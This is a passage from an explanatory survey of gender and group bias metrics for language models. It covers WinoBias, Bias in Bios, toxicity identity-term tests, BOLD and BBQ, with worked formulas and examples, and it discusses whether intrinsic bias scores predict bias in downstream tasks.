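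Metrics also give conflicting results on real classifiers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hate speech detectors on two kinds of word vectors. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with one kind, and 4 points lower with the other. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech against men with both. Either problem can do harm, because a detector with low precision censors harmless posts and one with low recall lets abuse through. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) suggests that in hiring, a gap in false positive rates may be more forgivable than one in true positive rates, because a low true positive rate leaves out qualified people.

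### WinoBias

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", an example from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, the person screaming is presumably the patient, so "she" is the farmer. A system that relies on stereotypes will choose the nurse.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. Every sentence has a version with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun, so that one version fits the stereotype and the other contradicts it. In some sentences, working out who the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world, while in others grammar is enough. For example, in "The nurse visited the farmer and thanked her for the eggs", "her" cannot refer to the nurse.

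The score is a difference in F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100. A system passes if, for both kinds of sentence, it does equally well whether the sentence matches the stereotype or contradicts it. All three systems Zhao and colleagues tested failed, with an average gap of 21.1 points.

| System | World knowledge: fits stereotype | World knowledge: contradicts it | Grammar: fits stereotype | Grammar: contradicts it |
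|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Hand-designed features | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural network | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

These gaps are much larger than anything Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary text. When they swapped the genders in a standard coreference test set, the neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, and the score of the system with hand-designed features fell from 61.3 to 60.3. Ordinary text usually offers other clues, and the systems mostly use them. WinoBias deliberately removes those clues, so its score measures what a system relies on in hard cases, not how often it misreads a normal document.

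The definition of a stereotype is also crude. Zhao and colleagues used official statistics on the share of women in each occupation and classed a job as stereotypically female if women held more than half of the positions. "Secretary" (95% women) and "carpenter" (2%) are clear cases, but this rule also makes "editor" (52%) a stereotypically female job and "salesperson" (48%) a stereotypically male one. Zhao and colleagues note that WinoBias can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias.

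### Bias in Bios

The biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues come closer to a real use. A classifier has to predict each person's occupation from a biography after the opening sentence, which states the occupation, is removed. In the paper's invented example, the remaining text about a nurse named Nancy Lee mentions her degree and her experience in patient support and diabetes. The dataset covers 28 occupations, from professors, with 118,400 biographies, to rappers, with 1,406.

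The score for each occupation is the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men. For surgeons and the simplest classifier, it is 54.5 − 71, or −16.5 percentage points. The gap also determines how far the classifier distorts the pool of candidates. If women are a share π of the surgeons, their share of the surgeons it recognises is:

π × women's rate ÷ (π × women's rate + (1 − π) × men's rate)

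With π at 14.6%, this gives the 11.6% reported earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds in which the people one classifier recognised became the candidates for the next, and the minority gender's share shrank each round.

Twenty-eight gaps are awkward to report, so researchers summarise them in different ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues correlate the gaps with the share of women in each occupation. Orgad and Belinkov also add up the sizes of the gaps. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, divide the women's rate by the men's instead of subtracting. A correlation shows only whether the gaps follow existing imbalances, and a sum shows only how large they are.

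A gap does not prove that the classifier reacts to gender itself. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the pronouns, the simplest classifier changed its prediction for only 5.5% of the biographies, and a classifier based on word vectors changed its prediction for 12.2%. When they deleted both names and pronouns, the gaps shrank but did not disappear, and the correlation for the simplest classifier fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. Other programs could still predict the person's gender from the remaining text about two-thirds of the time. Men and women may describe themselves differently, or may specialise in different parts of the same occupation. The reason makes little difference to a female surgeon whom the classifier misses, but a developer needs to know it to fix the problem.

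### Toxic comments and identity terms

Toxicity classifiers help websites find abusive comments. Because abusive comments often mention groups such as gay people and Muslims, the classifiers may learn to treat the names of those groups as signs of abuse. *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization* (2023) gives a test in which a comment by a proud woman should get the same score as one by a "proud gay woman".

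Larger tests use real comments. Steed and colleagues used just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled by people as toxic or not, and looked at 50 terms for groups. A term's score is the false positive rate among comments that contain it, divided by the rate among all comments. If a classifier flags 5% of all harmless comments but 15% of the harmless ones containing "gay", the score for "gay" is 3. (The formula printed in their paper has the labels the wrong way round and would measure missed abuse instead.)

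The gap in false positive rates depends on a threshold that is not part of the model. A toxicity classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the website chooses the threshold above which it takes action. Suppose that harmless comments normally score below 0.3 and toxic ones above 0.7, but harmless comments about gay people score between 0.4 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.35, the classifier flags all the harmless comments about gay people and no other harmless ones, so the gap is 100 percentage points. At 0.65, it flags no harmless comments, and the gap is zero.

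*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes five measures that need no threshold. Three are versions of the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. One of these compares harmless comments about a group with toxic comments that do not mention it, and a low value indicates a risk of false positives. In the example above, this AUC would be a perfect 1, because a threshold of 0.65 still separates the two sets. The other two measures, called average equality gaps, compare comments with the same label, for example harmless comments about the group with other harmless comments, and would detect the shift. Borkan and colleagues recommend using all five, but describe a case that none of them detects, in which one group's scores are more spread out but have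 the same average.

Borkan and colleagues published nearly 2 million comments for such tests, 450,000 of them labeled for the groups mentioned. All these measures depend on correct toxicity labels, and Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are not always correct. If annotators wrongly mark a dialect as rude, a classifier that reproduces their labels will appear to make no mistakes.

### BOLD

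Open-ended prompts have no right answer, so error rates can't be used to evaluate the text a model writes in response. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) measures the tone of the text instead. Language models were given 23,679 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia to continue, such as "A flight nurse is a registered" and "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The prompts cover 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology.

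Automatic tools then score the continuations for sentiment, toxicity and "regard", meaning how favourably a text portrays the group, whatever its general tone. Other tools look for emotions such as anger and joy, or for signs that a text is about a man or a woman. The bias is the difference between groups in the share of texts that a tool gives a particular label, such as negative. Across the models and Wikipedia's own text, 8.2% of texts about African Americans were negative in sentiment, compared with 4.9% of those about Asian Americans.

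The choice of measure can reverse the apparent direction of bias. Sentiment was negative in 6.9% of texts about male actors and 4.7% of texts about female actors, which suggests a bias against men. But in the texts written by GPT-2, Dhamala and colleagues found negative regard for 33.0% of the women and 27.9% of the men.

The choice of metric can also reverse the result within a single set of texts. For 3,009 continuations by BERT about jobs in the arts and entertainment, counting words such as "he" and "she" gave 1.52 male texts for every female one, while classifying each text by its most gendered word gave 0.86. Both methods classified more than 90% of the texts as neutral, so the ratios were based on the few that remained. The second method relies on static word vectors debiased by a technique that Gonen and Goldberg showed to be superficial, so an extrinsic metric can share the problems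 of an intrinsic one.

Results also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, gave GPT-2 five BOLD prompts and generated 100 sentences from each. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%. The experiment was small and measured overall negativity rather than the gap between groups, which might have changed less. Still, two teams can't compare their BOLD results for a model unless they used the same settings. Randomly swapping or deleting words in 500 generated texts had a smaller effect, lowering the negative share from 13.6% to 12.2%.

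The prompts are another source of error. Cao and colleagues found toxic and stereotyped content in the religion prompts, which pushes a model towards hostile text about some faiths. Only 12 prompts cover Hinduism. A model can also look nearly unbiased by matching Wikipedia, the standard of comparison, which is itself skewed. In science and technology, the most-gendered-word method found 6.6 male texts for every female one in Wikipedia and 7.7 in GPT-2's output.

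Dhamala and colleagues replaced the names of people and groups with neutral placeholders before scoring, so that the names themselves could not affect the scores. They also checked several of the tools against crowd workers' judgements. These steps limit the tools' bias, but they don't establish which tool to trust when two disagree.

### BBQ

The questions in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*) have correct answers, so scoring does not require a separate model. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates about documented stereotypes and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover nine categories, such as age, religion and disability, and two combinations of categories.

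In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher. The question asked is who is bad at maths, and the possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". The ambiguous condition gives no more information, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated condition adds a sentence that shows which child is meant, for example that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing. Other versions swap the two children, so that the right answer contradicts the stereotype as often as it confirms it.

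Each item also has an opposite question, here "Who is good at math?". Without it, a model that simply preferred the answer "the girl" would look as if it held the stereotype. An answer counts as biased if it is the girl for the first question or the boy for the second. The score for disambiguated questions is:

s_DIS = 2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

It ranges from −100%, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 100%, when every one fits it. A model that answers everything correctly gets 0, because half of the correct answers fit the stereotype. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues apply the same formula to the ambiguous answers and multiply by the error rate:

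s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 30 of its other 40 answers are biased. The part in brackets is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5, and multiplying it by the error rate of 0.4 gives 20%. Because every answer to an ambiguous question other than "unknown" is wrong, the score equals the number of biased answers minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the number of questions, or (30 − 10) ÷ 100.

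When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, none of the 2021 models chose the correct answer, "unknown", more than 67.5% of the time. Between 56% and 77% of their errors on these ambiguous questions matched the stereotype, and the share was highest for UnifiedQA, the strongest model. On disambiguated questions, accuracy was up to 3.4 percentage points lower when the right answer contradicted the stereotype.

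Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero shows only that a model's answers on a small sample of American stereotypes had no consistent direction, not that the model is unbiased. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) tested nine small instruction-tuned models, and nearly all the bias scores were within 15 points of zero. But the Qwen2.5 models among them had an F1 of only about 16% on the ambiguous questions. Manduru and Domeniconi call this vacuous neutrality, where a model looks fair because it guesses or keeps giving the same kind of answer.

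The formula can give a low bias score to a model that strongly prefers one group. On the disability questions, one Qwen model chose the stereotyped group about 154 times as often as the other group. A model that always named the disabled person would give a biased answer to every negative question and the opposite answer to every non-negative one, so it would score exactly 0. Parrish and colleagues included the non-negative questions to cancel out such a preference, which they regard as a different kind of bias from the one they measure. Their paper reports accuracy next to the bias score, so the 2025 criticism applies mainly to people who quote the bias score alone. A model can also be both competent and low in bias. Phi-3.5-Mini, for example, had an F1 above 90% on the ambiguous questions.

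BBQ is still widely used, sometimes in modified form. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists studies that apply it to models from RoBERTa to GPT-4o, along with Chinese and Korean adaptations and a version in which models continue a story. *B-score* (2025) removed the "unknown" option to force a choice. This shows which answer a model prefers, but not whether it would have given that answer if it could have declined. *MASCRDM* (2026) keeps the original formulas but computes the probability of each answer instead of having the model write one. It also replaces a denominator of zero with 1, so a model that answered "unknown" to every disambiguated question would score −100%, the same as a model that contradicted every stereotype.

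Even versions of the same benchmark can use different formulas for bias. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses a multilingual version of BBQ. The score for ambiguous contexts is equivalent to the original, but the score for disambiguated contexts is the number of correct answers where the context supports a stereotype, minus the number where it opposes the stereotype, divided by the number of questions. If a model gets 10 of 100 disambiguated questions wrong, each time by choosing the stereotype, the original score is 20% and the new score is 10%.

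### The test items and the task data

Changing a test's wording can alter its result as much as changing its formula. On BBQ's gender templates, UnifiedQA gave biased answers more often when choosing between first names such as "Robert" than between labels such as "man", although the templates were nearly identical. It also responded differently to "Black" and "African American". Preethi Seshadri and colleagues (2022) and Nikil Selvam and colleagues (2023) found similar effects in other bias tests.

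Results can also depend on the mix of items in the test set. Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa classifier on the biographies and tested it on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, one balanced by repeating biographies and the other by deleting some. The correlation between the gap in true positive rate and the share of women in an occupation barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. For the gap in precision, the correlation went from 0.71 on the original set to −0.80 with repeated biographies and −0.89 with deletions. The original figure implies that precision is higher for women in occupations dominated by women, while the other two imply that it is higher for men there.

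This can happen because of how precision is calculated. Most nurses are women, so in the original data a woman whom the classifier labels a nurse is more likely to be one than a man given the same label. Balancing removes that advantage and leaves the classifier's tendency to label too many women as nurses. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, which makes sense for comparing models. But a recruiter searches a population that isn't balanced, and so will encounter the original precision.

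More broadly, Orgad and Belinkov object that researchers treat a dataset and a metric as one package. WinoBias sentences can yield a gap in F1, a count of stereotyped choices or even a score on internal vectors, and all of these are called gender bias. Of 36 papers they surveyed, mostly on debiasing, about a third reported no extrinsic metric, and the rest usually reported three or fewer, typically without explaining the choice. They advise holding either the dataset or the metric fixed while varying the other.

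A task score also reflects both the underlying model and the data used to train it for the task. After Zhao and colleagues replaced names in the training data with placeholders, their neural network had a gap of 21.3 points on the world-knowledge sentences. Substituting debiased word vectors cut the gap to 7.9. Keeping the original vectors but adding a gender-swapped copy of the training data cut it to 5.9, and making both changes cut it to 1.1. The separate reductions, 13.4 and 15.4 points, add up to more than the whole gap, so it can't be divided into a part due to the vectors and a part due to the data. Steed and colleagues attribute most of the gap in their own classifiers to the task data.

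Orgad and Belinkov nevertheless prefer extrinsic metrics, because they show who is harmed and how. If a program that filters CVs has a lower true positive rate for women, qualified women lose interviews, whereas the consequences of a high WEAT score are unclear. Parrish and colleagues defend BBQ on similar grounds. It counts a bias only when the bias changes the answer, so it misses some biases that a test of probabilities would detect. The argument is strongest for biographies and toxic comments, where each error means that someone is overlooked or silenced. It is weaker for WinoBias, since a misread pronoun harms someone only if a larger system acts on it or a reader sees the result.

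## Whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones

An auditor who measures bias in a model's vectors to predict bias in a recruitment classifier assumes that the score captures a real association in the model, such as one between "surgeon" and "he", and that the classifier uses this association when it reads biographies. If both assumptions hold, lowering the score should make the classifier miss fewer female surgeons.

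An intrinsic score can fail to predict an extrinsic one for three reasons. The score may depend more on the researcher's choice of words and templates than on the model. The task may not depend on the association being measured. Debiasing may also change only the distances that the metric measures, as happened with the vectors that Gonen and Goldberg examined.

Most researchers measure intrinsic and extrinsic bias in a set of models and calculate the correlation between the two scores. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises.

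### Embeddings with more and less bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many embeddings that differed in bias but were otherwise much alike, so they debiased some and "overbiased" others, using two methods. The first changes the text before training. It lowers bias by deleting some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and raises it by deleting some that contradict one, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". The second, Attract-Repel, changes the vectors after training. It moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to lower bias, and does the reverse to raise it. The researchers checked that both methods moved the clusters of similar words, which removing a gender direction does not do.

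They applied both methods to word2vec and to fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from vectors for fragments of the word. For each version, they calculated WEAT effect sizes, trained a system for a task while keeping the vectors fixed, and measured the system's gaps in precision and recall. The English tasks were coreference resolution, tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detection, tested on 10,000 tweets the team had labelled as targeting men, women or neither. The two Spanish tasks were detecting hate speech against women and detecting hate speech against migrants.

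Spanish needed new WEAT lists because an earlier team had translated the English ones literally, keeping names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class. Almost all the translated nouns for science and art were also grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender have closer vectors regardless of meaning. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues balanced the lists by gender and wrote a new test for bias against migrants.

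No relationship held across the tasks, languages and types of embedding.

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative correlation for precision | Positive correlation for recall, but only after changes to the training text |

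Coreference was the most likely place to find a link between intrinsic and extrinsic scores, since WinoBias and the WEAT lists both concern careers. Moving "she" closer to a career word directly helps a system connect the two in a sentence. The link may be absent for fastText because words share fragments. The vector for "childish" includes the vectors for "child" and "ish", so a change aimed at one word affects others in ways that are hard to predict.

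The English hate speech result combines two opposite trends. The correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when the team altered finished vectors and moderately negative when they altered the training text. A developer could not have predicted from the change in WEAT alone whether the recall gap would grow or shrink. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They tested only one intrinsic metric, on static embeddings and classification-style tasks, but thought larger models would probably make the relationship even less clear.

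### Nineteen language models

Cao and colleagues looked for the same link in contextual models. They scored 19 unmodified published models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, separately for several groups, and defined each model's bias as the variance of its scores across groups. For example, if a toxicity detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about Christians, 5% about Jews and 11% about Muslims, the mean is 7, the differences from it are −2, −2 and 4, and the variance is (4 + 4 + 16) ÷ 3, or 8. A detector that wrongly flagged 7% for every group would have the same mean but a variance of 0.

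Variance measures how unequal the scores are but not which group is worse off. A model could have unfavourable associations with Muslims and write hostile text about Christians, and still have high variance on both metrics. Even a strong correlation would therefore not show that the same group is disadvantaged before and after adaptation.

Cao and colleagues compared two intrinsic metrics, CEAT and a log-probability score, with four extrinsic ones. Two of the extrinsic metrics came from fine-tuned toxicity and hate speech detectors, and two from the toxicity and sentiment of text the models generated from BOLD prompts. Across gender, race and religion, this gave 24 correlations, ranging from −0.58 to 0.73. Thirteen were negative, and few of the positive ones were statistically significant. StereoSet predicted stereotypes in the BOLD texts no better, with correlations of −0.32 for gender,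 −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion.

They then tested whether the correlations were weak because the metrics were mismatched. CEAT had used pleasant and unpleasant words, but several of the extrinsic metrics measured toxicity. They replaced those words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words that were frequent in a set of online comments. For gender, this raised the correlation between CEAT and the toxicity of BOLD texts from 0.21 to 0.91. Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity metrics rose and one stayed the same, though many were still not significant.

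Other adjustments achieved less and left the correlation close to zero. Restricting StereoSet and BOLD to the racial groups they share raised their correlation from −0.18 to 0.08, and using StereoSet's own sentences as prompts raised it to 0.02. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) objects that Cao and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentence pairs with a separate classifier's labels for generated text, which are very different measures. That classifier was also trained partly on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so faults in those datasets could affect the extrinsic score too.

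Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues and compared the resulting gaps with several intrinsic metrics. A version of WEAT that uses the target word's own vector correlated strongly with the gaps, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. They recommended combining intrinsic metrics with tests on real tasks, where systems allocate resources.

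### Matching the two measurements

The jump to 0.91 suggests that the weak correlations in the negative findings may reflect a mismatch between metrics, such as an intrinsic one about school subjects and an extrinsic one about jobs, rather than the absence of a link.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with matched word lists. One of the original WEAT tests compared mathematics with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations, so Katô and Miyao took their target words from the WinoBias occupations and used "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attributes. They generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias.

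With matched words, the correlations between WEAT and the WinoBias gaps were between 0.83 and 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText. With the standard lists, they were between −0.22 and 0.11. This is the best evidence that an intrinsic score can track task bias, but Katô and Miyao used the matched words, and words close to them, to raise and lower the bias in the embeddings as well as to measure it. They were therefore changing the vectors for the occupations in WinoBias, whereas the weak correlations came from embeddings in which a different set of words had been changed. The result shows that strong, targeted changes to the vectors carry through to coreference, but not that an auditor could have detected the same bias in ordinary embeddings by choosing better words.

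Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero led to a biased system, with a gap in F1 of about 0.1 on WinoBias, where F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

Matching had much less effect for hate speech. Although Katô and Miyao took words from the tweets themselves, the correlations between WEAT and the performance gaps stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. They had predicted that if words typical of African American English lie close to hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets in that dialect, which lowers precision and raises recall for those tweets. The precision and recall gaps should therefore move in opposite directions, while the F1 gap may hardly change. All eight correlations for precision and recall, across race and gender and both types of embedding, had the predicted sign, but only one had a p-value below 0.05.

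Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in kind. A coreference system has to link a pronoun with an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole message, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

### Gender information inside a fine-tuned model

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, replaced the word lists with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, in this case gender, from a model's internal vectors. They trained it on growing portions of the data and tested it each time on the rest. The sooner the probe predicts well, the fewer bits it takes to record everyone's gender for someone who already has the vectors. They call this saving compression, and a higher value means gender is easier to extract.

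They also reversed the earlier experiments by changing the task data and looking inside the model, rather than changing the vectors and observing the task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the original biographies, from versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and from a version without first names and gendered words. They then froze the rest of the model and retrained only the final layer, which makes the prediction, on the original biographies.

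In the table, task bias is the correlation between the gap in true positive rate and the share of women in an occupation.

| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | Task bias | Task bias after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by deleting biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

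Deleting biographies seemed to work very well, but most of the bias came back with the new final layer. The model's internals had changed little, and its compression had stayed close to the original's. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial. It may be enough for a developer who deploys the classifier unchanged, but reusing the model for another task could bring the bias back.

The final layer can also remove bias by itself. When Orgad and colleagues trained only a final layer on balanced data and left the published RoBERTa model beneath it unchanged, the task bias was only 0.15. The model's vectors were the same as before, so no intrinsic score computed from them could have reflected the difference.

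Compression was a better predictor than CEAT, which hardly distinguished the occupation classifiers from one another. Orgad and colleagues report r-squared, the share of the variation in one score explained by a straight-line fit to the other. For occupations, the best result was for the sufficiency gap, which compares the true occupations of women given a certain label with those of everyone given that label. Its r-squared was 0.202 before retraining and 0.567 after. For coreference, r-squared reached 0.844 without retraining.

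The coreference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Models trained with additional gender-swapped sentences had a compression of about 1.5 and an average F1 gap of about 2.4 points, compared with about 2.0 and 7 points for the other models. The models therefore form two clusters, and a line through two clusters fits well even if compression and the F1 gap are unrelated within each cluster.

Orgad and Belinkov then repeated the occupation analysis with the same classifiers and extrinsic scores, but measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of the biographies. R-squared fell from 0.567 to 0.025. They concluded that an intrinsic metric needs data closely related to the task.

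That requirement removes much of the convenience of intrinsic metrics. The probe needs a fine-tuned model and biographies labelled by gender, and someone who has those and the correct occupations can calculate the gap in error rates directly. The probe is still useful for finding bias that a final layer conceals, which was Orgad and colleagues' purpose.

### People in the text and people who write it

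Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that nobody should have expected a link between association bias and empirical fairness. They define association bias as differences in how a model represents words for different groups, and empirical fairness as equally good performance for users from those groups.

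Their argument uses an imaginary population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners who share a vocabulary of seven words. One word is positive, one is neutral and one is negative. The other four are "northern", "eastern", "western" and "southern", which people use only as negative terms for another group. A quarter of the time, northerners say "eastern", easterners say "western", westerners say "southern" and southerners say "northern". A program that learns to recognise sentiment from their messages will associate all four group names with negativity.

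Suppose a developer now removes the association from "northern", so that the word no longer counts as evidence of any sentiment. The change is meant to help northerners, but it doesn't because they never use the word. The program works worse for southerners, because it can no longer interpret a word that makes up a quarter of their vocabulary.

The repair would help northerners if they used "northern" more than other people do, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption, and cite research suggesting that it is often false. For example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user of Chinese social media is a young woman, and American Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans do. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since group members use them in their own way, but they are too rare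 to account for large differences in performance.

Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 masked models. They measured fairness by comparing the models' guesses for a missing word with those of women and men who had completed the same sentences. They measured association bias with the log-probability score and two versions of WEAT, and which models were most biased often depended on the measure. The smaller version of RoBERTa had one of the stronger biases by the log-probability score, but the smallest gender gap on one of the two fairness metrics.

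They report only the signs of the correlations, although anyone can calculate the sizes from their published scores. If one ignores the direction of the log-probability bias, five of the six correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and that same fairness metric, is about 0.61, so the more biased models tend to have larger gaps. One value out of six could be due to chance, but it weakens the claim that the metrics are uncorrelated.

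Cabello and colleagues point out that their question differs somewhat from that of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. WinoBias measures errors on sentences about women and men, whereas Cabello and colleagues measure how well a model serves women and men as users. Their argument applies most clearly to a toxicity detector that labels African American English as rude, since the speakers' own words cause the errors. It applies less to WinoBias, where the association between an occupation and a pronoun can itself cause the wrong answer.

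### What the points in a correlation are

The studies also disagree partly because they measure the correlation across different units. A study may compare intrinsic and extrinsic bias across separate models, altered versions of one model, or occupations within one model, and each comparison answers a different practical question.

For a developer choosing among models, the right data points for the correlation are separate models. Cao and colleagues, Delobelle and colleagues, and Cabello and colleagues all compared models, as did Lum and colleagues when they asked whether standard benchmarks agree with more realistic ones. But models also differ in size, design and training text, and any of these differences could create a correlation or hide one.

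Comparing altered versions of one model is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a repair will work. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this with static embeddings, as did Katô and Miyao. Steed and colleagues did it with a model they then fine-tuned. The answer depends on how researchers alter the model, as the two opposite trends for English hate speech showed. It also depends on what they alter. Orgad and colleagues changed the task data, so their correlations show whether an intrinsic metric can detect a repair made during fine-tuning, not whether lowering the metric before fine-tuning would reduce task bias.

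Correlating bias scores across occupations is the right choice for someone who wants to know which jobs a system will handle worst. *Bias after Prompting* compares a model's bias score for each occupation before and after adaptation. A strong correlation between the two sets of scores shows that the pattern across occupations has persisted, but the total amount of bias may have grown or shrunk.

An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Positive numbers favour men.

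| | Intrinsic score, surgeon | Intrinsic score, nurse | Task gap, surgeon | Task gap, nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 20 points | −20 points |
| Model B | 0.3 | −0.3 | 10 points | −10 points |

Within each model, the intrinsic scores correctly predict which gender the system will favour in each job. But they wrongly predict which model has the larger task gaps, because Model B has the larger intrinsic bias and the smaller gaps. A researcher could therefore report a perfect positive correlation by comparing jobs within a model, or a perfect negative one by comparing the two models.

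*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured how strongly eight recent models link certain Chilean surnames with high status, and how much those surnames change the models' ratings of otherwise identical candidates. The correlation between the two measures was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames. Both measures come from the models' answers to prompts, so the study concerns stated associations rather than internal vectors.

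### Small samples

Most comparisons include very few models. For each number of models, the table gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Delobelle and colleagues | 5 | 0.88 |
| Abdullah X, across models | 8 | 0.71 |
| Cao and colleagues, BOLD texts | 12 | 0.58 |
| Cabello and colleagues | 13 | 0.55 |
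| Cao and colleagues, fine-tuned detectors | 19 | 0.46 |

Cao and colleagues left seven models out of the BOLD tests because those models were unsuited to writing text, so 12 remained. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test with 12 models would fail to detect it more than half the time. Their correlation of −0.32 for gender stereotypes is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.76 to 0.31. That rules out a strong positive link between those two metrics but not a weak one. For the eight models of Abdullah X, the range is about −0.59 to 0.79, which is too wide to rule out much.

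Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat every model as independent evidence. The 19 models include four sizes of ALBERT and four of GPT-2, which share a design and much of their training. Running many tests also raises the risk of false positives. If none of the first 24 correlations that Cao and colleagues calculated reflected a real link, about one would still be significant by chance. The correlation of 0.91 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was the largest of a dozen new correlations and is based on 12 models.

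Noise is another problem because it pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variance in each score is random, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.4. Bias scores that change with the template or the sampling temperature are very noisy, so a weak correlation may reflect the metrics as much as the models.

### Lowering the score and watching the task

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by changing a model's intrinsic bias and measuring the model on the task before and after. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. They asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". They then trained the models to make the two answers about equally likely,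 while penalizing changes in the models' responses to neutral prompts.

The gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06 for Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 for Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 for Phi. Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and altered models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk from short descriptions. The altered model was fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness. When they instead froze the models and trained a simple classifier on their vectors, the altered model was fairer in 24.

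These results support the last part of the chain more directly than any correlation does, although the improvements were often small. On the income task, the gap between the shares of women and men that the fine-tuned models predicted to be high earners fell from 0.308 to 0.303 for Llama, from 0.313 to 0.303 for Gemma and from 0.342 to 0.331 for Phi. Cutting the intrinsic gap by 85% or more therefore reduced this task gap by about 3% at most. On the credit data, the smallest of the three datasets, the corresponding gap for Llama more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118.

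## Fine-tuning and the bias transfer hypothesis

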